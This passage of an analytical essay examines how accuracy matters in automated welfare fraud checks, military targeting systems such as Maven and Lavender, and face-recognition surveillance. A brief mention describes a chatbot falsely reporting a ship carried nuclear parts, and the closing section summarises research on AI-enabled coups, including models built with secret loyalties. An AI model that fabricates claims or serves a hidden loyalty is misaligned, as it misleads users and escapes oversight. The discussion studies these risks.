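Under the all-or-nothing rule, a more accurate model can do more financial damage. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 families, 100 have a gap like that one in their records, and the state has overpaid them by about €16,700 in total. A perfect model flags only those 100, and the state takes back €1 million. A mediocre model flags 50 of them and 50 families with complete records, who manage to prove it, so the state takes back €500,000, half as much. With proportional recovery, the perfect model's flags would cost the 100 families about €16,700 in total.

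A better model would still have spared some people. Families whose paperwork was in order could lose their allowance while they tried to prove it, and a model that ignored nationality would probably have put fewer foreign parents through this. But greater accuracy could not have made it reasonable to demand €10,000 over a €200 gap.

That part of the harm had a legal remedy. For years, the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, had accepted that the law required full recovery. In October 2019 it reversed itself and ruled that the authority could recover a proportionate amount, although the law had not changed. A parliamentary inquiry, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), blamed ministers, officials, Parliament and the courts, and the government resigned in January 2021. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each is due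 at least €30,000, or at least €1.2 billion in total.

### How much of the harm came from software?

In the British, Australian and Michigan schemes, a computer first flagged people as suspect. In the Dutch affair, the risk model flagged some people and investigators flagged others. The schemes differed in how a suspicion led to a loss of income.

| Scheme | Software or data | Law or policy | Burden of proof |
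|---|---|---|---|
| Child Benefit checks | Took a planned flight with no recorded return as a sign of absence | Let HMRC stop payments as soon as it had doubts | Parents proved residency after losing the money |
| Robodebt | Spread a year's income evenly over every fortnight | Ministers and officials used averages the law did not allow | Claimants had to find old payslips |
| MIDAS | Treated a mismatch or an unanswered form as fraud | Allowed a penalty of four times the overpayment | Claimants had about ten days to answer online |
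| Dutch childcare affair | Used nationality in a risk score | Officials and courts required full recovery | Parents had to prove every cost, often without knowing what was missing |

Better information would have helped most in Australia. If the tax office had had records of income for each fortnight, the same comparison would have shown that the woman in the example owed nothing. Michigan's software could have produced fewer false discrepancies by matching wages more accurately, but it still would have had no evidence of intent. In Britain, ferry and train records clear some people, but a parent who cancelled a trip remains a suspect until someone asks her whether she travelled.

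These errors were all harder to discover because claimants had to disprove the debts. An agency that has to prove a debt finds out when its evidence is poor. Otherwise, it can record each person who gives up as a success, and its figures may look best where claimants are least able to respond. People discover error rates like Michigan's only by reviewing old cases.

However, the software was more than a minor cause. Australia's department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but it investigated only about 20,000 discrepancies a year because staff had to work through them. Automation raised this to as many as 20,000 a week. Officials could have calculated the unlawful averages by hand, but they could hardly have used them to pursue more than 400,000 people.

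### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model meant to decide which welfare applications needed further investigation. Caseworkers had been making that choice themselves. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how the developers chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and past benefits, and left out nationality and gender. The city consulted outside experts and tested for bias before using the model on anyone.

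The tests immediately showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers had trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Leaving out nationality hadn't prevented the bias, because other characteristics can carry much of the same information. When the developers gave some of the old cases more weight in training and others less, the difference largely disappeared.

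In 2023 Amsterdam tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications over about three months. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. It also sent more applicants for investigation than the caseworkers had, and was no better at choosing them. The city dropped the project that November, after spending roughly €500,000.

One explanation is that the new applicants differed from the old ones, so weights that had balanced the past data skewed the results for the new ones. The imbalance could also be due to chance, because splitting a few hundred flags by sex and nationality leaves small groups. Weighting also cannot fix a gap in the training records, which cover only people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate, so the model learns little about everyone else.

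The failure of this one model, which had a small set of training data and only 15 characteristics, doesn't show that a fair and useful model is impossible. The city learned of the model's faults within months, and with a tiny fraction of the harm caused by the Dutch childcare affair, because it compared the model with its caseworkers and was willing to stop. The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients in Amsterdam, had objected to the statistics and also doubted that the city should treat applicants as fraud risks in the first place.

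### Universal Credit in late 2026

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is now trying something similar on a much larger benefit, Universal Credit, the main payment for people on low incomes. It is testing a model that picks claims for review, and it says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

DWP already carries out Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether someone is getting the right amount and can reveal an underpayment as well as an overpayment or fraud (Welfare Benefits Unit, *Targeted Case Review*). These reviews have expanded quickly since 2022 and will reach millions of people in the coming years, according to *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026).

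Four weeks before news of the test, DWP answered a question from the MP Ben Spencer about such models. He had asked how many claims they had sent for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals proved justified, and how the rates differed between groups. DWP said it did not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The answer and the test are compatible if a review doesn't count as a fraud investigation, but that distinction may not mean much to a claimant who has to send in bank statements because a model selected her.

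DWP has more experience with a model that checks requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. In summer 2025 this was the only machine learning model it used at scale. According to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, the department said the model was about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk advances. That comparison doesn't show how many flags are wrong. If 5% of the control group were high-risk, 15% of the flagged requests would be, and the other 85% would be false alarms.

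DWP's own assessment of this model found that it was more likely to flag people aged 35 and over than younger people, although its flags on the older group were less likely to be right. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as it would expect. The model also flagged foreign nationals more often than British ones, but staff rejected the same share of flagged requests in both groups, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*.

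Equal rejection rates don't guarantee equal treatment. Suppose the model flags 10% of foreign nationals and 5% of British nationals, and staff reject 30% of the flagged requests in each group. Then 7% of all foreign applicants are checked and found eligible, compared with 3.5% of British applicants. Whether that is fair depends partly on how often each group makes false claims. The rejection rate can't establish this, because staff mainly see requests the model has flagged.

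A useful trial of the new review model would include some claims chosen at random, and the staff checking the claims wouldn't know which ones the model had picked. DWP could then publish how many people with correct claims it had reviewed in each group, and how many errors the model had missed. It would also need to follow up with people who never replied before recording them as correctly flagged.

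## What part has AI error played in mistaken military strikes?

A mistaken air strike kills people and, unlike a wrongly stopped benefit payment, cannot be reversed, so every useful check has to come before anyone fires. Armies also publish much less than benefits offices about how often they are wrong, and most of the public evidence about AI in recent strikes comes from anonymous officials.

### How software helps to choose a target

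Armies use decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks options while a person formally decides. The main American system for targeting is Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that it combines satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data, and lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging. *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* (Bivens) describes a demonstration in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer showed how users can switch types of data on and off on a single display.

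Fixed targets, such as barracks, usually come from a list that analysts prepare long before a war. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps the list for Iran, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers are supposed to recheck each target in the day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Mobile targets, such as missile launchers on trucks, aren't on the list, so staff have to find them during the fighting. Albergotti's sources said in March 2026 that the military mostly used AI for mobile targets.

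Maven can then suggest which targets to strike and in what order, and calculate the munitions and fuel for each. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). A commander still approves the strike.

Language models are a more recent addition to the targeting process. Anthropic's Claude scans and summarises documents, and The New York Times (2026) reports that it helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, may have had a larger role. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that American forces struck about 5,000 targets in 96 hours and that Grok had generated 2,000 of them. "Generated" could mean that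 Grok identified new targets or that it retrieved existing ones from a database. If it only retrieved them, a mistake may have come from the database rather than the model.

### Where an error can enter

Some mistaken strikes begin with sensor errors and involve no AI. In one such strike, in October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The military's own investigation found that the plane had moved away from its planned position, so its targeting system pointed the crew to an empty field. The crew then chose a large building nearby that seemed to fit the description they had.

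A classifier, the software that labels objects in an image, can also be wrong. Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The software has presumably improved since then, but camouflage remains a problem. The Air Force Times article also quotes Matviyuk, who said of Ukraine's drones that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets.

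These figures don't show which kind of error Maven made. Software could be described as 60% accurate if it finds 60 out of 100 tanks and never mistakes a truck for a tank, or if it mislabels 40% of all the objects it processes. If there were also 900 civilian trucks on the road, the first kind of software would mark none of them as tanks and the second would mark 360.

People can fool a classifier on purpose. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a test in which eight US Marines got past a system trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree.

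A database can be out of date even if the sensors and classifiers work perfectly. In May 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that his agency had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms office but had the wrong location for it. The databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. One intelligence officer had doubted the target, but his concerns did not stop the strike.

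Language models can add their own errors by stating things that no source supports. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, mentions a special operations analyst whose chatbot falsely reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces nearly boarded the ship. This incident is the clearest recent example of a military error that came from the AI itself, although it did not end in a strike.

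People who are supposed to catch these mistakes may accept a wrong label instead. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crootof blames automation bias. She writes that the ship's combat system had labelled the plane a fighter jet, and that the crew accepted the label although a fighter is half the size of an airliner. The navy's investigation suggests that the crew was more at fault than the system, because the system's recordings showed the plane climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

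### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab during classes. The strikes across Iran had begun at 9.45 that morning, and the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later, according to Amnesty International (2026). The school was next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

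The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Crootof gives at least 175 dead, and Iranian state media reported 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, though many accounts call the site a girls' school.

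The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Two weapons specialists told TIME (2026) that a video from that day shows a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that Iran does not have. The missile was diving towards a clinic beside the base, so the video alone doesn't prove what hit the school. The United States has said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base but, as of June, had not officially admitted harming civilians, according to Airwars. President Trump first blamed Iran, but by June he was saying that "mistakes are made" and that nobody had done it on purpose.

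Anyone who looked at recent pictures could have seen that the building was not a barracks. Torpey reports that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and that a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the Americans had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and it considered this failure worse than simple negligence. The State Department rejected the report as not credible.

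### What anonymous officials say went wrong

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but kept its findings secret, so explanations of how the school became a target rely on leaks. In March, The New York Times reported a preliminary finding that Centcom had used coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) database that still listed the school as part of the base. Sources likewise told The Washington Post (2026) that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

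According to Torpey, Bloomberg reported in June that an analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The people who planned the strike never saw the note. According to The Decoder, the DIA had been slow to move from its old database to a newer one, and when Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson referred only to the thorough work of its analysts.

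A former DIA analyst said in a Sky documentary that this kind of neglect was normal, according to Woodcock and Dorsey's summary. He said the agency's rules required staff to recheck fully prepared targets every three to five years, but many records had gone much longer without a review. Iran had hundreds of thousands of potential targets, and analysts had fully prepared only a small fraction. He said analysts had repeatedly warned their superiors, and that the agency's leaders considered the situation acceptable.

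Maven's part is less certain. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that staff had entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users had expected Maven to warn them about old records or contradictory intelligence, though it is not clear why.

The same officials blamed the speed of the campaign. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time for extra checks. The Pentagon had also cut about 90% of the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths, leaving fewer than 20 people. Centcom's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams looked at the Minab site before the launch.

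These accounts are detailed and mostly consistent, but several of the sources may have had reasons to shift blame. An officer who approved the target list might blame the software, and someone who worked on the software might blame the database. Only the full report could show which records and warnings the staff saw.

Members of Congress have asked for that report several times, most recently in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that it had been almost finished for months and that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff to hold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Its reported findings are flawed intelligence, old images and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December.

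### Would a better model have spared the school?

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, said in March that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had missed the changes in the satellite images and left public information out of the database. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because even an internet search could have revealed the school.

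Albergotti is probably right about the origin of the error. But the software that compares images normally ran only after a reviewer had noticed something odd, and it's unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. If nobody ran it, a more accurate version would have made no difference. Albergotti wrote six months before Bloomberg's sources described users who expected Maven to catch stale records. If those sources were right, some people trusted Maven to find an error that other people had made.

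According to Torpey, a Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. People familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data's quality.

Even if both statements are true, Minab could still be a functionality failure, because some users expected Maven to catch outdated records and it apparently did not. Maven may have ranked the targets as its makers intended. A better ranking model would have recommended a Revolutionary Guard base just as readily, since the record it received didn't mention a school. Users needed either a function that checked whether records were current or a clear statement that Maven didn't have one.

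Crootof holds the Pentagon responsible. In 2022 it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, partly by using AI, and hired about 166 people to carry out the plan. Under Hegseth it abandoned the policy and cut most of the jobs. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification had caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan, so it made sense for the staff to check identities.

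A rough calculation supports her argument. If one person needs half an hour to compare a target's record with recent images and a public map, checking a thousand targets would take 500 hours. Centcom's former team of ten, working 12-hour shifts, could have finished in just over four days, a short time for a list that took years to compile. The one person who was left would have needed six weeks. Such a check would very likely have found the school, although the old team might not have reviewed every target.

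Woodcock and Dorsey think the argument over whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow. In their view, AI turned old records into strikes much faster and left people less time to question the records, even if it did not create the faulty intelligence. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London similarly says in MyJoyOnline that the emphasis on speed leaves very little time to verify targets.

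If they are right, a more capable system could make things worse. One that prepared 2,000 targets a day from the same database would presumably include more stale records, and reviewers would have half as long for each. But the Belgrade bombing suggests that this kind of mistake doesn't require speed. The embassy was the only target the CIA proposed in an 11-week campaign, and it still got through. The databases held an old address, and nobody heeded an officer who had doubts.

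The argument about speed depends on what Centcom would have done without Maven. It might have struck fewer targets on the first day and checked each one properly, or it might have struck fewer and still hit the school, because a Revolutionary Guard base near the coast would be high on most target lists. Records of how long reviewers spent on the Minab file, and what they opened, would help settle this. If they had an hour and never looked at a recent image, speed was not the main problem.

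Speed may also affect how the law judges such mistakes. The law of war requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that if armies get used to choosing targets at the speed of software, they will come to treat whatever checks they have time for as all that is feasible. But the pace of the first day in Iran was a choice, and an army that could have waited four days can hardly claim that a half-hour check wasn't feasible.

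### Using more AI to check the intelligence

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify the target. Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. By November, Palantir was making civilian protection part of its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to automatically check targets against public services such as Google Maps and pass anything odd to a person. The Pentagon has since announced an initiative on AI agents with a similar aim.

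Checking target records for places that are now civilian is a much safer job for an unreliable system than choosing targets. Suppose 1,000 of a database's 100,000 records describe such places. A checking tool catches 900 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,000 records, or 4,950. Only about 15% of its warnings would be right. In a fraud check, that would be disastrous for the people wrongly flagged. Here, an unnecessary warning takes up some of an analyst's time or delays an attack on a real military site.

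Reviewers who assumed that every record without a warning was safe would miss the same 100 civilian places that the tool misses. But that would be worse than having no tool only if they could have found more than 900 of the 1,000 by themselves. The former DIA analyst's description of records that nobody had reviewed for years suggests that they would have found far fewer. For a database in such a poor state, even a tool that reviewers trusted too much would probably save lives.

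The new check would do less where public maps are poor. The Minab school was easy to find online, but a village clinic without a website or a family sheltering in an abandoned barracks would not be. The benefit could also disappear if commanders took the check as a reason to go faster. Woodcock and Dorsey mention a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. If each target took half an hour to check by hand, keeping up would take 500 people working without a break.

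### Lavender and the war in Gaza

The disputed software at Minab worked with a list that people had written, but in Gaza the Israeli military allegedly used software to write the list. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and described the system in *‘Lavender’* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call.

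According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned from data on known members and looked for people with similar characteristics, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

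The number depended on the threshold, which officers could change. One source said that when the army used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, the system began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers. Those people may well have resembled militants in the data, because they worked for the same government and talked to some of the same people.

Officers checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were right, and the army then approved wide use of the system. That 90% is a positive predictive value. If it held for all 37,000 names, 3,700 people were wrongly marked for killing, even though Gaza had about 2.3 million people and the system would have wrongly flagged only about one civilian in 600. Few fraud checks have a false positive rate that low.

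One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check would catch a woman whom Lavender had flagged by mistake, or a man who had given his phone to his wife. It would not catch a man who merely resembled a militant in the data, so most false positives would presumably have passed.

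This seems to strongly support the trust version of the claim, since the officers said that Lavender did well on a sample and that the army then did very little checking. But the army was also under pressure to find more targets, and it might have rushed the checks on a worse system too. The six officers were anonymous, and the sample showed how often Lavender agreed with intelligence analysts about who was a militant, but the analysts could be wrong.

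The Israeli military denied the central allegation, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The Guardian soon reported on a recording from 2023 in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described using machine learning during fighting in 2021 to find new militants from data on known ones. He said that people made the decisions. The recording makes the military's blanket denial hard to accept, but it doesn't confirm the reported 20 seconds or 37,000 names.

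In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. Named fighters would then make up roughly 17% of the dead. The military disputed the figures, and some of the fighters killed may not have been identified. The figures cover every kind of attack, so they don't measure Lavender's accuracy.

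Most of the civilian deaths could have come from strikes on correctly identified targets. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and that it often bombed targets at home because they were easier to find there. Suppose the army makes 100 such strikes, each of which kills the target and ten bystanders, and 10% of the targets are civilians misidentified as militants. The strikes kill 1,010 civilians, including the ten misidentified targets. If perfect software led the army to cancel the ten mistaken strikes, the other 90 would still kill 900 civilians. If the army struck ten real militants instead, 1,000 civilians would die.

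Some families died when the target was not home. Another program, which the officers called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when a marked man came home, but the strike could come hours later, after he had left again. Better tracking would have prevented some of those deaths.

In other cases the tracking worked. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that Israeli officers had used an AI tool to analyse the phone calls of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, and estimate where he was. Israel bombed the area on 31 October 2023 and killed him. Airwars counted more than 125 civilians killed in the same attack.

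## When is a reliable system the greater danger?

Correctly identifying Ibrahim Biari didn't protect the civilians around him, and sometimes the correct identification is itself the harm. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police identified him from pictures on social media and stopped him in the metro a week later, and a court fined him 20,000 roubles. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that police had used face recognition and ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The software identified him correctly, and police using a less reliable system might not have found him.

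### The loss of obscurity

Woodrow Hartzog, a professor of law and computer science, argued that face recognition is "bad when it's inaccurate, but even worse when it's accurate". He made the remark in an interview with Northeastern University in May 2019, the month San Francisco banned police from using the technology. He accepted that regulation or better algorithms could reduce the errors. But the uses people find most attractive, such as catching criminals and finding missing people, require cameras everywhere and widely shared databases. If the technology worked fully for these purposes, nobody could be anonymous in public.

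His argument is about obscurity, the protection people have because information about them is hard to find or piece together. A stranger on a bus can see your face but would have to work to learn your name. Suppose an officer needs two hours to put a name to one face in a protest photo. Naming 10,000 protesters would take 20,000 hours, or about ten officers working for a year, so the police would probably pursue only the organisers. Software that takes a second per face could suggest names for everyone in under three hours.

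Errors preserve some of this protection. If only one suggested name in ten is right and an officer still needs two hours to check each, finding a correct name takes 20 hours, and the police would have done better without the software. If nearly every name is right, they can skip the checks.

The same could be true of other surveillance tools, but *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, by Hartzog and Selinger, calls face recognition "the most uniquely dangerous surveillance mechanism ever invented". *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI* (Stark, 2019) summarises their reasons: people can't easily hide or change their faces, governments already hold databases linking faces to names, and video cameras are cheap and common. Faces are also central to social life, so covering yours all day would make it much harder to interact with other people.

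Hartzog later added to the case for a ban in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, arguing that even harmless uses make people accept the technology more widely, and that American law speeds this up. The law could do so through the constitutional protection against searches, which depends partly on whether people reasonably expect privacy. If travellers get used to face scans at airports, they may expect less privacy in the street, and a court may then protect less of it. On this view, a rule that allows only good uses won't hold for long.

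That prediction is the weakest part of the argument, because San Francisco's ban shows that a city can stop. A ban would also leave some crimes unsolved. But Hartzog needs only a substantial risk that some governments will slide into mass surveillance, and accuracy makes mass surveillance more tempting.

Stark argues that face recognition would be discriminatory even if it were technically perfect, because turning faces into numbers encourages people to sort each other by race. This argument is more convincing for software that labels people by ethnicity than for software that checks whether two photos show the same person. Police could still use perfect matching software in a racist way, but the racism would come mainly from whose faces they chose to search for.

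### Why errors weaken a ruler's control

Political scientists studying civil wars have a theory of why a repressive government would want accuracy. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), Stathis Kalyvas distinguishes selective violence, which punishes individuals for what they have done, from indiscriminate violence, which punishes people for where they live or which group they belong to. Selective violence gives people a reason to obey. If soldiers burn a village whatever its residents do, staying loyal protects nobody, while the rebels may offer some protection.

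To use violence selectively, an army needs to know who helps the enemy. Armies have usually depended on local people to tell them, and neighbours can denounce each other to settle private quarrels. In his study of villages in the Greek civil war, Kalyvas found that selective violence was most common where one side was dominant but not in full control. People there felt safe enough to inform, and there were still enemies to inform on. Surveillance software might supply names in places where nobody is willing to inform.

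A short formula captures the main point. Let t be the chance that the government punishes someone who resists it, f the chance that it punishes someone who doesn't, and S the penalty. Someone who resists expects a punishment of tS, and someone who obeys expects fS. Obedience therefore saves

deterrence = (t − f)S

People obey if they expect resisting to harm them more than they think resistance is worth. A "false positive" here is someone the system flags who has not resisted, although in an unjust state the people who have resisted may have done nothing wrong either.

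In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 1,000 resist, and the penalty is ten years in prison. An unreliable system has t = 0.6 and f = 0.3, while a reliable one has t = 0.9 and f = 0.01.

| | Unreliable system | Reliable system |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence, (t − f)S | 0.3 × 10 = 3 years | 0.89 × 10 = 8.9 years |
| Resisters punished | 600 | 900 |
| Bystanders punished | 29,700 | 990 |

The reliable system gives people nearly three times as strong a reason to obey and punishes one-thirtieth as many bystanders. Errors both weaken the government's control and hurt more people. To get the same deterrence from the unreliable system, the government would have to raise the sentence from 10 years to about 30, and nearly 30,000 bystanders would also serve that longer sentence.

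Lowering the threshold may not help the government. If flagging more people raised t from 0.6 to 0.7 but also raised f from 0.3 to 0.45, deterrence would fall from 3 years to 2.5. If t and f were equal, obeying would not reduce a person's expected punishment, however cruel the penalty.

Even if every punishment in the town is unjust, the unreliable system punishes 30,300 people and the reliable one 1,890. By that count, the unreliable system does about 16 times as much harm. Accuracy is worse only if the count includes people who are never punished, such as those who stay at home instead of protesting, or if accuracy keeps the government in power much longer. If each system punished that many people every year, and an uprising ended the unreliable one after two years, the reliable one would have to keep the same government in power for 32 years to punish as many. Some dictatorships last that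 long, but strong deterrence would leave fewer resisters to punish over time, so the case against accuracy is mainly about lost freedom.

### Does better surveillance strengthen regimes?

The most direct evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. In the quarter after unrest in an area, local police bought more face recognition software and high-resolution cameras. The increase doesn't show whether the purchases worked, because the places that bought the most also had the most protests.

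The researchers used the weather to get around this. Good weather makes protest more likely, and the police can't affect it. Suppose good weather normally brings four extra protests to an area, but only one to an area whose police already have a lot of face recognition. The difference suggests that something in the second area discourages people from protesting even when conditions favour it. These numbers are invented, but the study did find that good weather led to less additional unrest where police had already bought more face recognition.

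This result has important limits. The areas that bought the software weren't chosen at random, and police who bought a lot of it may have become stricter in other ways too. The incidents come from a database of news reports, so a local government that got better at hiding protests would appear to have prevented them. The most important limit here is that the study measured purchases, not accuracy. Face recognition could reduce protest because it finds protesters or because people believe it will, and the data can't separate the two.

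Evidence from Syria is closer to the question of accuracy, although it concerns internet surveillance rather than AI. In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) sorted reports of killings by the Syrian government into targeted and untargeted ones. A larger share of the killings were targeted where people had more internet access, which the government could monitor, than where it had restricted access. Kalyvas's theory would predict this if better information allowed more selective violence. But the government chose where to restrict the internet, and may have done so where it already planned to attack everyone.

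An early computer system provides some of the best evidence that badly aimed violence backfires. During the Vietnam War, the American military used an algorithm to turn answers to a long questionnaire into a security score for each hamlet. Planners saw only a rounded score, so two nearly identical hamlets could get different scores, and the one with the worse score was more likely to be bombed. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2018) compared hamlets on either side of the rounding cutoffs and found that bombing increased the communist insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government.

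*Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) found contrary evidence in Chechnya. It compared villages that Russian artillery had shelled, often more or less at random, with similar villages that had not been shelled. Insurgent attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. This is compatible with Kalyvas's theory. He expects indiscriminate violence to fail mainly when a rival can protect people from it, and the Chechen insurgents may have been too weak to do so. A government with no serious rival, the kind that many people worry about, may therefore manage quite well without accurate targeting.

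### How a bad system can still serve a ruler

The formula uses the true chances of punishment, but people act on what they believe. If the police catch only one protester in ten and everyone thinks they catch nine, the threat deters people as well as if the police did catch nine, until people learn otherwise. Penney (2016) found in *Chilling Effects* that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the American government. Readers had no particular reason to think anyone was being punished for reading these articles.

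Errors can even add to this fear. The simple version of the formula treats all innocent people alike, but those who look unusual may be much more likely to be flagged. Suppose that under the unreliable system, an innocent person who prays in public, uses foreign apps or talks about politics has a 30% chance of punishment, and one who avoids all of these has a 5% chance. With a ten-year sentence, ordinary obedience cuts the expected sentence by three years compared with resisting, while extreme caution cuts it by (0.6 − 0.05)S, or 5.5 years. A government that wants people to give up religion or politics altogether might prefer these errors to an accurate search for rebels.

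Something like this seems to have happened in Xinjiang, in western China, where the authorities detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale. Police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathered data on residents and flagged people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app connected to the platform and found, in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), that the system treated lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door, as suspicious. According to classified documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published as the *China Cables* (2019), the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which the documents called education and training, and arrested another 706.

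A system that flags people for their electricity use is presumably terrible at detecting terrorists. But within days officials had locked up about two-thirds of the people it flagged, which suggests that they wanted a reason to detain people more than an accurate list. A weak system can serve as a pretext because it makes a political decision look technical. Better engineering or statistics wouldn't have helped the people detained, because neither would have persuaded the officials to stop.

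So the formula describes a government that wants people to follow a known rule, such as "don't protest". It applies less well when a government wants to frighten a whole group or has already decided whom to punish. Accuracy matters less to such governments, and they endanger people whether or not the software works.

### What happens when a ruler no longer needs people?

A ruler also needs people to carry out orders, and they can refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union, the KGB's elite Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently capable AI could remove this check by replacing soldiers and officials. It warns that a head of state could deploy military AI that obeys only him, that someone could secretly build a loyalty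 into a model, or that a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves.

A toy calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose an illegal plan needs the help of 100 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that nobody refuses or exposes it is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. If AI cuts the number of people needed to ten, the chance rises to about 60%.

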